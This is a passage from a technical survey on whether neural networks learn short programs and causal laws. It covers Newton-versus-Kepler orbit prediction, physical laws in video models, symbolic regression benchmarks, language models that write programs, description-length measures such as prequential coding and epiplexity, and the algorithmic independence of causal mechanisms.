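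They also tested the force law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², directly. They trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the forces at the other points poorly. Then they trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

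A formula search will return something arbitrary if predictions follow no simple law, so these formulas do not mean that the network computes cosines of cosines. The test itself also has a problem. The orbit of a light planet does not depend on the planet's mass, so even someone who knows Newton's law cannot determine the force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit, which fix the unknown constant and leave only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move visibly, and it did no better.

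Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such networks instead learn just enough to predict what can come next. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal moves. When they were trained further to reconstruct the board, their reconstructions often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the same next moves as the real board. The original training had required them only to predict which moves could come next, and many different boards allow the same moves. Similarly, a network can predict an orbit from its shape without computing any force.

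### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three features of the set-up. The first was how the network received positions. The set-up divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about 2 million kilometres wide. Each bin had its own list of 768 adjustable numbers, which started at random, so neighbouring bins were initially no more similar than distant ones. After training, the best linear formula for recovering a bin's location from its numbers had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network without an accurate map of space cannot easily compute the distance r in the force law.

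In smaller experiments with sine waves, doubling the training data cut the map's error (1 − R²) by more than half, while doubling the number of bins multiplied it by about 2.5.

A network that takes coordinates directly as numbers doesn't need to learn a map, but it faces the second problem, instability. The network used its own predictions as inputs for the next step, so errors built up, and simulated planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to correct small errors. With a suitable amount of noise, direct coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every amount of data tested. Without noise, direct coordinates could do worse than bins on large data sets, which probably explains why Vafa and colleagues found that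 bins worked better.

The improved network still did not learn Newton's law. When it could use the previous 100 positions, linear formulas recovered the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal signals almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only the last two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The long window was therefore the third cause of this failure.

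Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they determine both where the planet is and how fast it is moving. If r_t is the position at step t, Δt is the time between steps and M is the mass of the sun, then

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GMΔt² r_t/|r_t|³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. For a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, the step used in the experiment, the formula predicts that the positions (0.98007, −0.19867) and (1, 0) are followed by (0.97993, 0.19867). The true next position is (0.98007, 0.19867).

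Kepler's method predicts a planet's next position from its whole orbit. Every ellipse with the sun at one focus satisfies |r| = p − ax − by, where |r| is the planet's distance from the sun, x and y are its coordinates relative to the sun, and p, a and b are constants of the orbit. Three earlier positions are enough to find these constants. The planet's next place on the ellipse then follows from Kepler's rule that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

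Both methods have short programs and need the same amount of information about each orbit. Newton's method needs two numbers for the planet's position and two for its velocity. Kepler's needs four numbers, for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation and the planet's place on it. Any difference in program length is small enough that the choice of computer could reverse it. The window, rather than description length, explains why one network found ellipses and the other found forces.

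The short window gives the network only the direct causes of the planet's next position, which are its current position and velocity. The long window adds information that has no direct effect on the planet but helps with prediction. If one of two positions is off by 0.01, the velocity calculated from them is off by 0.05, or 5% on the circular orbit above. A fit to 100 positions averages out such errors. Liu and colleagues found that networks with longer windows predicted better, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing the one that had not learned the causal mechanism.

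If the data also included comets that pass the sun once, spacecraft that fire their engines, and systems of three bodies, the shortest description would then use forces, because Newton's law covers all of these cases while Kepler's ellipses would need a separate description for each. Even so, gradient descent with a long window might not switch to forces.

The evidence for a Newtonian network is also limited. The force on the planet depends only on its current position, which is part of the input, so the force may be readable from the network's signals even if the network does not use it. The researchers also chose the window knowing that Newton's law needs exactly two positions, although they supplied less knowledge than the designer of a special arithmetic unit does.

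### Physical laws in generated video

A video model generates video from text or an opening image, and has to learn physics from pixels. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints.

*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) measured this with 40 simulated experiments. In each, a model generates a video from an image and a description of what happens next, and software measures quantities in the video. Many tests use ratios, so they do not depend on the video's scale or speed. For example, a ball thrown at 45° should rise to a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before landing. The score is out of 100, with 15% of the weight on visual consistency and the rest on physics. The best of eight models, ByteDance's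 Seedance 2.5, scored 57.76. None of the eight came from Google or OpenAI.

| Experiment | Correct result | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected vessels of water | Levels become equal | 96.5 | 99.0 |
| Pendulum with wide swings | Period grows with the swing | 58.3 | 79.9 |
| Free fall | Distance grows as time squared | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| Collision of equal masses | Momentum is conserved | 15.2 | 26.1 |
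| Melting ice with a stone inside | Water level falls | 3.5 | 15.0 |

The low scores for collisions fit the idea that abrupt events are hard, but the scores for free fall do not, because its law is a polynomial of degree 2, as smooth as any in the benchmark. Every free-fall video passed the check for visual consistency, so the models failed on the physics. Smoothness is evidently not enough for a model trained on general video to learn a law accurately.

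The measurements seem sound in simple cases, since computer animations made to obey the laws scored 97.5 on average for physics. On generated videos, the software agreed with a human rater's ordering of two videos 51.6% of the time, not far below the 56.6% agreement between two human raters.

Another approach compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. The Physics-IQ benchmark uses 66 experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. A model typically receives a frame and a text prompt and generates the next five seconds. The score depends on where, when and how strongly things move, and on how closely the pixels match. The differences between the two takes show how close a match to expect. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that about a third of the prompts were unclear or wrong, and that 30% of the videos contained irrelevant movement that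 affected the score. Fixing these problems and changing the scoring method moved one of the six tested models from first place to third and another from fourth to last. Small score differences on the original benchmark are therefore weak evidence that one model captures physics better than another.

General video models can learn a physical law much more accurately from suitable data. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained six of them on 5,206 short animations of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The loss measured only how well the models generated the video and included no physical law. None of the models produced a normal swing before this training. Afterwards, the best one, Wan 2.2, placed the object within 19 millimetres of its true horizontal position on average, which is less than one pixel. The same base model had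 an average score of only 22.7 on free fall in Gao and colleagues' tests. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that general training data limits what these models learn about physics more than the network or the loss does.

Li and colleagues also tested how much of the pendulum's law the models had learned. For small swings, the lamp responds in proportion to the shaking and resonates at its natural frequency, and all six models reproduced this. For larger swings, the period depends on the angle:

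T ≈ T₀(1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is the period of very small swings and θ is the largest angle in radians. The exact formula makes the period 7.1% longer at 60° than at 10°. Five of the six models reproduced this lengthening, although the effects behind it made up only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training videos.

Of these five models, only Wan could usually work out the state of the lamp from a single image. When the researchers gave HunyuanVideo an image of the lamp released from 60°, it generated a video in which the lamp stayed frozen in place. When they gave it two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, it generated a correct swing, with a period that grew with the angle. HunyuanVideo had learned the law but could not infer the lamp's state from one image.

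In further tests with a double pendulum and a rocking block, the models reproduced sustained motion more accurately than brief impacts. The videos had 24 frames per second, so an impact lasting a few milliseconds fell between frames, and the models had to infer it from the change in motion afterwards.

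## Do methods that search for short formulas and programs do better?

A computer can search for a short rule directly, instead of training a network and hoping that it computes one. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, and program synthesis searches for a program. These methods can find exact rules that gradient descent misses, but the computation needed grows quickly as the rule gets longer.

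### How a search for formulas works

Symbolic regression starts from a grammar, which lists the operations, variables and constants a formula may contain. Each formula is a tree in which every operation has its inputs as branches.

The simplest search tries every tree in order of size. Genetic programming, the most common alternative, keeps a population of formulas, removes those that score badly, and makes new ones by changing or swapping branches of the rest. A network can also guide the search. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt et al., 2026) describes systems in which a network writes formulas symbol by symbol and receives a reward for those that fit. Other systems use a transformer, trained in advance on many formulas, to translate a table of numbers into a formula. The best methods usually tune the constants separately, sometimes by gradient descent.

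The score adds a penalty for length to a formula's error. Description length measures both the penalty and the error in bits. Suppose a grammar has eight symbols (x, c for a constant, +, −, ×, ÷, sin and exp), so each symbol takes 3 bits. Suppose also that the value of each constant takes 10 more bits. The formula c₁x² has five symbols (× c × x x, with each operation written before its inputs) and one constant, so it takes 25 bits. The formula c₁x² + c₂sin(c₃x) has 12 symbols and three constants, so it takes 66 bits.

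If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the data give each measurement to the nearest 0.01, a measurement takes about log₂(4.13s/0.01) bits once the formula is known. Let s be 0.10 for the short formula and 0.08 for the long one:

| Formula | Bits for the formula | Total for 20 measurements | Total for 200 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁x² | 25 | 132 | 1,099 |
| c₁x² + c₂sin(c₃x) | 66 | 167 | 1,075 |

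The extra term saves 0.32 bits per measurement, so it pays for its 41 bits after 128 measurements.

### From AI Feynman to current benchmarks

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark released AI Feynman in 2020 and tested it on formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. AI Feynman shrinks the search by looking for properties such as symmetries. For example, if the output depends only on the difference between two variables, one new variable can replace both. Miles Cranmer's PySR, from 2023, evolves several populations of formulas in parallel and repeatedly simplifies them and tunes their constants.

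SRBench, the standard benchmark since 2021, has 130 problems with known formulas. On these, *MorphingNet* (2026) reports a nearly perfect fit (R² above 0.999) for 97.0% of problems without noise, 96.3% with 1% noise, and 70.1% with 10% noise. With a simple rule for choosing among the candidate formulas, the result at 10% noise was only 33.2%. Before a final clean-up step, the median formula for noiseless data had 59 operations and 216 constants, far more than the laws in physics textbooks. *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores* (2025) reports that a method called Brush fits about 84% of the problems with or without noise, while AI Feynman's accuracy drops significantly as noise increases.

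Exact recovery is much rarer. Kahlmeyer and colleagues tested five symbolic regression systems, at their default settings, on 1,000 secret formulas. PySR recovered 29%, the older gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three recovered essentially none. They also measured how many parts each formula shared with the true one. Plain linear regression scored 0.25 on this measure, close to the second-best system's 0.28. Most systems produced complicated formulas whose structure was largely wrong.

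Formulas are even harder to recover from real measurements. In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods on data that included 12 sets from physics and astronomy. Only one method retrieved an accepted law, the relation between a pulsating star's brightness and its period.

A formula from the wrong family can also fit its data well and still extrapolate as badly as a network. On the six planets Kepler knew, the search result closest to Kepler's law for the length of a planet's year had an R² of 1.00 after rounding. But it used tanh, which levels off, so its predictions, converted back to years, never reach 40, while Uranus takes 84 years to orbit the sun.

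When a search does find the right form, the formula extrapolates well. In an example by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, PySR learned from the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling and predicted the later temperatures well. A polynomial fitted to the same data predicted that the object would cool below room temperature.

### Language models as formula searchers

Language models can propose formulas using what they know about a subject, but they may be remembering the answer. LLM-SRBench is designed to prevent this, with 239 problems that rewrite known equations or add invented terms to them. On the chemistry equations with invented terms, *MOT-SR* (2026) reports 86.1% numerical accuracy with small language models. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that, across the benchmark, every method it compared found the right formula structure for less than 10% of the problems. These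 results come from different tests, but both fit the pattern that accurate predictions are much easier to get than the correct formula.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 118 problems from current research. The models could run Python code for up to 30 rounds. On real data, a score of 50 meant matching the best published formula, and GPT-6 scored highest with 51.3. In a second test, the models chose experiments in a simulator whose hidden law was a published formula with new terms added. A model scored 50 for finding only the published part and 100 for finding the whole law. GPT-6 averaged 72.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 58.7.

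Fit was a poor guide to whether a law made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was more scientifically valid in only 53.6% of cases, counting ties in validity as half. In one nuclear physics problem, a model's best-fitting formula had a resonance peak that does not exist. Huang and colleagues also found that weaker models generated formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones, so they had more trouble choosing among candidates than generating them.

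### What the search costs

Aldeia and colleagues note that finding the best formula is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P equals NP. NP-hardness describes the worst case, but the number of possible formulas also grows rapidly in ordinary cases. If formulas are written as trees using four two-input operations, one variable and a constant, there are about 2.8 million trees with five operations and 8 × 10¹⁷ with 13. With nine variables and a constant, there are 4.3 × 10¹⁰ and 5 × 10²⁷. Many of these trees are equivalent, but removing duplicates does not stop the growth.

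Consistent with this growth, PySR recovered nearly all of the Feynman formulas with one to three operations and almost none with more than 13. Exhaustive search is reliable for short formulas. In one comparison by Kahlmeyer and colleagues, it recovered all 40 Feynman formulas tested from only five sample values per variable.

The grammar also determines which formulas count as short. If the eight-symbol grammar above had a single symbol for a wave, c₂sin(c₃x), in place of exp, the longer formula would take 60 bits instead of 66, and its better fit would make up for its extra length after 109 measurements. If the grammar had no sine, no formula of reasonable length would describe the wave exactly. Chaudhuri, in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, treats this choice as a way for people to supply an inductive bias. The bias helps when they guess correctly which operations the answer needs.

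A search can also extend its own grammar. Chaudhuri describes DreamCoder, which solves a set of problems, looks for pieces of code that recur in the solutions, and adds them to its library. Starting from basic operations on lists and numbers, it built vector addition, the dot product and the inverse square. With these in the library, it could express physics formulas as shorter programs, which made them easier to find.

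### Recurrent networks chosen by description length

*Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lan, Geyer and colleagues, 2021) applied search to recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, by minimizing the total length of a two-part code for the network and the data. The method stores each weight as a fraction, so a weight of 1/10 has a shorter code than 1117/50,000, even though 1/10 is larger. Penalties on the size of weights favor 1117/50,000 instead.

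This score changes in jumps, so gradient descent cannot minimize it. The researchers instead evolved 125,000 networks over 25,000 generations by adding and removing units and connections and changing weights. One task was to predict strings such as aaabbb, which have some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Once the first b appears, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string, including where it ends.

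The search found a network with perfect accuracy from 100 example strings, and the researchers proved that it is correct for strings of any length. The best of 84 configurations trained by gradient descent on the same strings scored 99.8%. This 0.2-point gap understates the difference, because a network that always predicts another b gets nearly every symbol right and is wrong only at the end of the string. On binary addition, also learned from 100 examples, the search scored 100% and gradient descent scored 74.9%.

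The search did not always do better than gradient descent. With 100 strings containing equal numbers of a's, b's, c's and d's, it reached only 68.6%, while gradient descent reached 99.8%. With 500 strings, the search reached 99.9%.

Gradient descent's failure to count could come from the search or from the quantity it minimizes. To separate the two, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM by hand that counts correctly at any length, described in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. This network was an optimum of the description-length score but not of the usual training loss, with or without penalties on large weights. An LSTM trained in the usual way first failed at 73 a's, two more than in the longest validation string.

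Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six small languages, including nested brackets and a fragment of English. They included a perfect network in the starting population. Evolution under the description-length score kept this network or replaced it with a shorter one that predicted about as well. For nested sums, the network shrank from 967 bits to 431. Under the usual penalties, or none, evolution moved to larger networks that fitted the training strings better and new strings worse. Gradient descent also moved away from perfect weights. However, the researchers tested this with only one penalty strength and on three languages where only small losses of accuracy could show up.

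These experiments show that optimizing the description-length score preserves a correct solution, which is easier than finding one. Each evolutionary run used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, while the gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer. Gradient descent can optimize the transformer objectives in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, but there too the optimizer failed to find the short solution from random weights.

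### Programs for small data sets

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one grid into the other. In 2025, Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC. For each puzzle, it trains a network of only 76,000 weights from scratch, using gradient descent to shorten a description of that puzzle's grids. So gradient descent can make progress on a description-length objective, at least in a network designed around the symmetries of the puzzles. SOAR, also from 2025, has a language model write and revise programs, then trains the model on its own attempts. It solved 52% of the public test puzzles.

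Programs can be useful even when they are slightly less accurate than a network. Chaudhuri describes a search that found a short program that uses the distance between laboratory mice and their accelerations to recognize when they sniff each other. It scored 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network, but a biologist can read it.

### Language models that write and test code

Trying all programs in order of length takes too long, because there are about 10²¹ strings of just ten keyboard characters. Singhal and colleagues let a language model choose which programs to try. The model saw 100 labelled examples and proposed up to five Python programs, and a computer kept the one that did best on another 100. They compared this with networks of one to two billion weights that had the same 200 examples:

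| Method | Parity of 10 of 100 bits | Palindromes | Primes of 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network trained from scratch | 51.3% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| Best fine-tuned language model | 50.7% | 49.7% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5 labelling inputs itself, with tools | 79.0% | 91.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5 writing programs, without tools | 50.4% | 50.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5 writing programs, with tools | 100% | 100% | 100% |

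With tools, the programs were perfect on 10 of the 13 tasks. For primes, GPT-5 first tried rules about the digits, then remainders, and finally wrote a standard primality test. On two tasks, pattern matching and the parity of three bits, programs found from inputs of length 10 were still perfect at length 100, while the trained networks' accuracy fell to about chance.

Tools probably matter for parity because they let the model run Gaussian elimination, which finds the ten relevant bits almost instantly.

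So a model trained by gradient descent can write a program for a function that other networks failed to learn by gradient descent from the same examples. The comparison is not quite direct, because those networks were much smaller than GPT-5, and nobody trained GPT-5's own weights on these labels. But the theorems on parity suggest that size alone would not have helped, because the gradient computed from these labels contains almost no information about the function.

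GPT-5 can learn to write code without following that weak signal, because people have already found the short programs for parity and primality and published them many times. Predicting the next symbol of such code gives useful feedback at every step, much as written intermediate products make parity learnable. Training taught the model which programs people write. The search for a program that fits the new examples happened after training, and a computer checked the candidates. This success is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis that deep learning is itself program synthesis.

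It also changes which programs count as short. If a model proposes a good program 1% of the time, about 370 attempts are enough to find one with 95% confidence, however long the program is. In effect, the model shortens the program's description to −log₂ 0.01, or about 7 bits. An unfamiliar program can be harder to find even if it is barely longer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% when the task changed from deciding whether a number is prime to deciding whether the number plus 47 is prime, which adds only three characters to the program.

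The advantage disappears when the data have no short exact rule. The programs did about as well as standard statistical learners on five ordinary data sets, including census and medical records. They came first on one and slightly behind the best method on the other four.

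## Can description length be measured so that it predicts what networks learn?

GPT-5's training makes familiar programs easy for it to find and unfamiliar ones hard, even when they have about the same number of characters. A measure of simplicity meant to predict learning could account for this difference by making the code used to describe the data depend on the learner. One approach counts the bits a network needs to describe the data as it learns. Another describes the data with programs but limits their running time.

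### Bits from a learning curve

A prequential code encodes data one piece at a time, each with a model trained on the pieces before it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a sender, Alice, who has the inputs and labels, and a receiver, Bob, who has only the inputs. They start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of the training. If the network gives the first label a probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits. Both then train on it, so their networks stay identical, and Alice uses the updated network to send the next label. Bob ends up with the labels and the trained network, even though Alice never sends any weights.

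Retraining after every label would take too long, so researchers usually retrain at a few data sizes and use each network for the next block of labels. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and the loss falls like this:

| Examples | Bits per label | Bits for the block | Bits above the final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 100 | 80 |
| 101–200 | 0.8 | 80 | 60 |
| 201–400 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 |
| 401–800 | 0.3 | 120 | 40 |
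| 801–1,600 | 0.2 | 160 | 0 |
| Total | | 560 | 240 |

If the final loss is 0.2 bits per label, encoding all 1,600 labels with the final network would take 320 bits. The other 240 bits are the area between the loss curve and its final level. They estimate how much the network had to learn about the rule. This area is small when the network learns the rule from few examples.

Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied prequential codes to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). They encoded the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, in 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length needed without a model. Listing just 1,000 weights at 32 bits each would take 32,000 bits.

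The area depends on which final loss one subtracts. If 1,000 labels are coin tosses, the loss on each is about one bit when it arrives. Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss on new data, which is also about one bit per label, so the area is near zero. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* subtracts the loss on the training data, which is near zero if the network has memorized the labels, so the area is about 1,000 bits. The first version counts only what helps with new examples, while the second also counts memorized labels.

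Neither version is an actual code for the network. Finzi and colleagues point out that the area is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may not be an upper bound itself. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an actual code. A student network generates possible training examples from a shared random seed, a teacher network picks one, and the message records only which one it picked. When the two networks' predictions match, the teacher can pick the first candidate, and the message is very short. These codes are often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones. At equal loss, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones.

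### Predicting when a network changes features

Marty and colleagues used prequential coding to predict which features of an image a network would rely on. In their theory, a network trained on N examples ends up with the model p that minimizes

L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits in the model, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label from using p instead of the true probabilities. Only the D(p) term grows with N, so with enough data the network in the bird example should switch from using the background to using the bird itself.

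They tested this on handwritten digits, where the network had to decide whether a digit was 5 or more. Each digit was red or green, and the images came from two environments with opposite colour schemes. In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Encoding the labels using colour takes 0.81 more bits per label than using shape. If the model that uses shape takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the one that uses colour, the network should switch from colour to shape at about 2,500 examples.

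In the second experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape predicted the label correctly at most 85% of the time. The two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. But a column of pixels at the edge of each image held a watermark, one of 50 patterns that occurred only in the image's environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify the environment and then use colour to predict the label, even if it had been flipped. This solution is more accurate than shape but takes more bits to describe, and it fails in a new environment. The theory therefore predicts that with enough data a network will stop relying on shape, the causal feature, and become less reliable outside its training environments.

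To estimate L(p) for each feature, Marty and colleagues trained networks on separate data sets in which they had shuffled all the other features. They then trained networks on the mixed data at many sizes and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images to see which one the network's accuracy depended on most.

Both switches occurred. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed data sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The predicted sizes were also close to the observed ones, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee. Making colour less predictive made the first switch happen earlier, and adding watermark patterns delayed the second. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it includes only models that use one type of solution at a time.

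### Limiting the running time

Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds a charge for running time to the length of a program:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of (|p| + log₂ t),

where t is the number of steps p takes. A 1,000-bit program that runs for about a million steps scores 1,020, and each doubling of the time adds one bit. Kt is computable, unlike K, but it still gives pseudorandom strings a low value because their generators are short and fast.

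Finzi and colleagues instead ask what an observer with limited time can predict. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data X, and generate samples, within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimizes

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can use. The average of log₂(1/P*(X)) is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to the observer.

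Pseudorandom strings have low K, but Finzi and colleagues proved that for an observer limited to polynomial time, nearly all of the strings' bits count as entropy and their epiplexity is close to a small constant. They also proved that if one-way functions exist, some data have epiplexity that grows without limit, but they proved only that it grows logarithmically with the data's length. The evidence that epiplexity can be large comes from experiments that estimate it from the training of neural networks.

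One experiment used elementary cellular automata, whose rules are all tables of eight bits. Transformers received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The programs for any two rules differ by only a few bits, and the first row completely determines the last, but the results were very different:

| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
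| 15 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Hardly fell | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

For Rule 54, a transformer that predicted 64 steps at once had higher epiplexity when given more computing power. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it learned moving patterns and what happens when they collide. A second type of transformer, which wrote out the row every four steps, did worse with little computing power. Beyond a threshold, however, its total description suddenly became shorter and its epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. So the short program gives the best description only to an observer with enough time to run it.

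The order of the data also matters. Apart from small terms, K(x) + K(y|x) equals K(y) + K(x|y), so describing x first takes as many bits as describing y first, but this equality can fail when computing time is limited. A transformer learned to predict eight steps of Rule 30 forwards as well as theoretically possible, but did not do so backwards. For the same reason, predicting an effect from its cause might be easier than the reverse, even if K is the same.

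Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on chess games written with either the moves or the final board first. The board is easy to work out from the moves, but the reverse is harder. With enough computing power, the board-first order gave higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first model did no better than the moves-first model on chess puzzles but was more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

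### Is the preference true by definition?

If a "short" description is defined as one that a network learns from few examples, then the claim that networks prefer short descriptions is circular. To make it a prediction, researchers have to measure description length in one situation and observe what the network learns in another, where the measurement does not already determine the result. The prediction should also be more accurate than simpler ones that don't use description length.

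*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves that, under certain conditions, the area under the training loss curve and above the final loss is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. But the code it uses gives short descriptions to weights that the same training procedure often produces, so weights the procedure rarely produces have long descriptions by definition.

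The paper also found a correlation of 0.92 between this area and the gap between test and training loss, across 540 image classifiers. The only other measure based purely on the weights reached 0.25. This makes the area useful for predicting the gap without a separate test set, but some of the correlation is expected because both quantities subtract the final training loss from a loss on unseen examples. The area uses the average of that loss over the course of learning, while the gap uses its value at the end.

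Marty and colleagues come closer to a real prediction, because they measured each feature alone and predicted what would happen when features competed. Their theory would have failed if networks had stayed with the first feature they learned, which one might expect from the almost total preference for linear features in Shah and colleagues' experiment.

However, their prediction can be restated without description length. Let ℓ(n) be the loss after n examples when only one feature is informative. Marty and colleagues also consider half-trained models, and one that stops at m examples has a total cost of

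∫₀ᵐ (ℓ(n) − ℓ(m)) dn + Nℓ(m).

If the loss is the same on the mixed data, the derivative of the code length with respect to m is (N − m)ℓ′(m), so the code is shortest at m = N, as Finzi and colleagues show for prequential codes in general. Its length is then the area under the learning curve up to N. The network should switch when this area becomes smaller for shape than for colour.

A simpler rule is that a network relies on whichever feature would give the lower loss on its own at that data size. The two rules can make different predictions. Suppose shape has the learning curve in the table of yes-or-no labels, and colour gives a loss of 0.6 bits from the start. Shape has the lower loss after 200 examples, but its total description length becomes lower only after about 533. Marty and colleagues do not compare their predictions with those of the simpler rule, so it is unclear how much counting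 bits improves the predictions.

Their success also depends on the kind of code. Finzi and colleagues found that prequential estimates are typically several times larger than requential ones. If that were true for the digit task, the requential code, which is shorter and more rigorous, would predict earlier switches and fit the results worse. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learning curves indicate what networks learn than that networks are biased toward the shortest possible description.

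A harder test would measure description length with one architecture and use it to predict what another learns. Marty and colleagues used the same small, fully connected network for both. Results on the Game of Life suggest that such predictions could fail badly, because the same 18-bit rule was easy for some networks to learn and nearly impossible for others.

Other researchers have measured features before the training they wanted to predict. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested how easily a feature could be extracted from a language model before fine-tuning. This measure and the evidence for the feature in the fine-tuning data together predicted whether the model would use it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the same approach to training with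 rewards. In its tasks, the description length of the misleading feature ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 times that of the intended one, so the misleading feature had the shorter description in some tasks and the longer one in others.

Predicting what networks learn may not require measuring description length in bits. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 study by Hermann and Lampinen in which two image features predicted the label equally well. Networks typically favoured the feature that a linear classifier could decode more accurately from their activations before training.

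The epiplexity theorem on pseudorandom data is not circular, because it covers all programs within the time limit. The cellular automaton results are nearly circular, because Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the same training that the results help explain. The chess experiment tested the models on two separate tasks, but the higher-epiplexity order helped on only one. Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task.

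Parity shows why it is hard to avoid both circularity and error. A fast program can compute the parity of a fixed set of 50 out of 100 bits, and naming the set takes about 96 bits. The formal definition limits the time for running the program but not for finding it, so a few thousand labels count as almost entirely structure. A network trained in the usual way would make no progress, so an estimate from its loss curve would count the same labels as random. Finzi and colleagues mention that the definition could allow only models that a given training procedure can reach. That would give the right answer for parity, but only by building what the network can learn into the definition.

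## Is the causal factorization still the shortest when Kolmogorov complexity is replaced by something computable?

Description length also offers a way to tell causes from effects. Janzing and Schölkopf argue that causal factorizations tend to have shorter descriptions than others, but they measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. Researchers have replaced it with several computable measures. Under some of these, the causal factorization still tends to be shorter. Under others it loses this advantage, and a badly chosen measure can make a non-causal factorization shorter.

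### The postulate

Suppose a graph of arrows runs from causes to effects among the variables X₁ to X_n, without loops. According to the postulate, the correct graph satisfies

K(P(X₁, …, X_n)) = K(P(X₁ | its causes)) + … + K(P(X_n | its causes)),

up to a constant. Janzing and Schölkopf credit this idea to Lemeire and Dirkx. The equation holds exactly when the mechanisms are algorithmically independent, which means that describing them together saves no bits over describing them separately. For example, altitude affects temperature, and a list of the altitudes of cities contains no information about how air cools with height.

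The postulate is an unproven assumption about nature. Janzing and Schölkopf considered deriving it from the principle that any similarity between two objects needs a causal explanation, but they decided this would be circular and made the independence of mechanisms a first principle. The postulate can fail, for instance when one engineer designs both the source of the x-values and the machine that turns them into y-values. If no graph satisfies the equation, they reject every graph and suspect a hidden common cause, biased selection of the data, or a causal loop.

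They did prove a related rule, the algorithmic Markov condition, for single objects such as texts or genomes written as strings of bits. If a short program computes each string from its direct causes and an independent input, then

K(x₁, …, x_n) = K(x₁ | causes*) + … + K(x_n | causes*),

again up to a constant, where the star stands for the shortest program that prints the causes. This rule cannot orient a single arrow, because K(x) + K(y|x*) always equals K(y) + K(x|y*) up to a constant.

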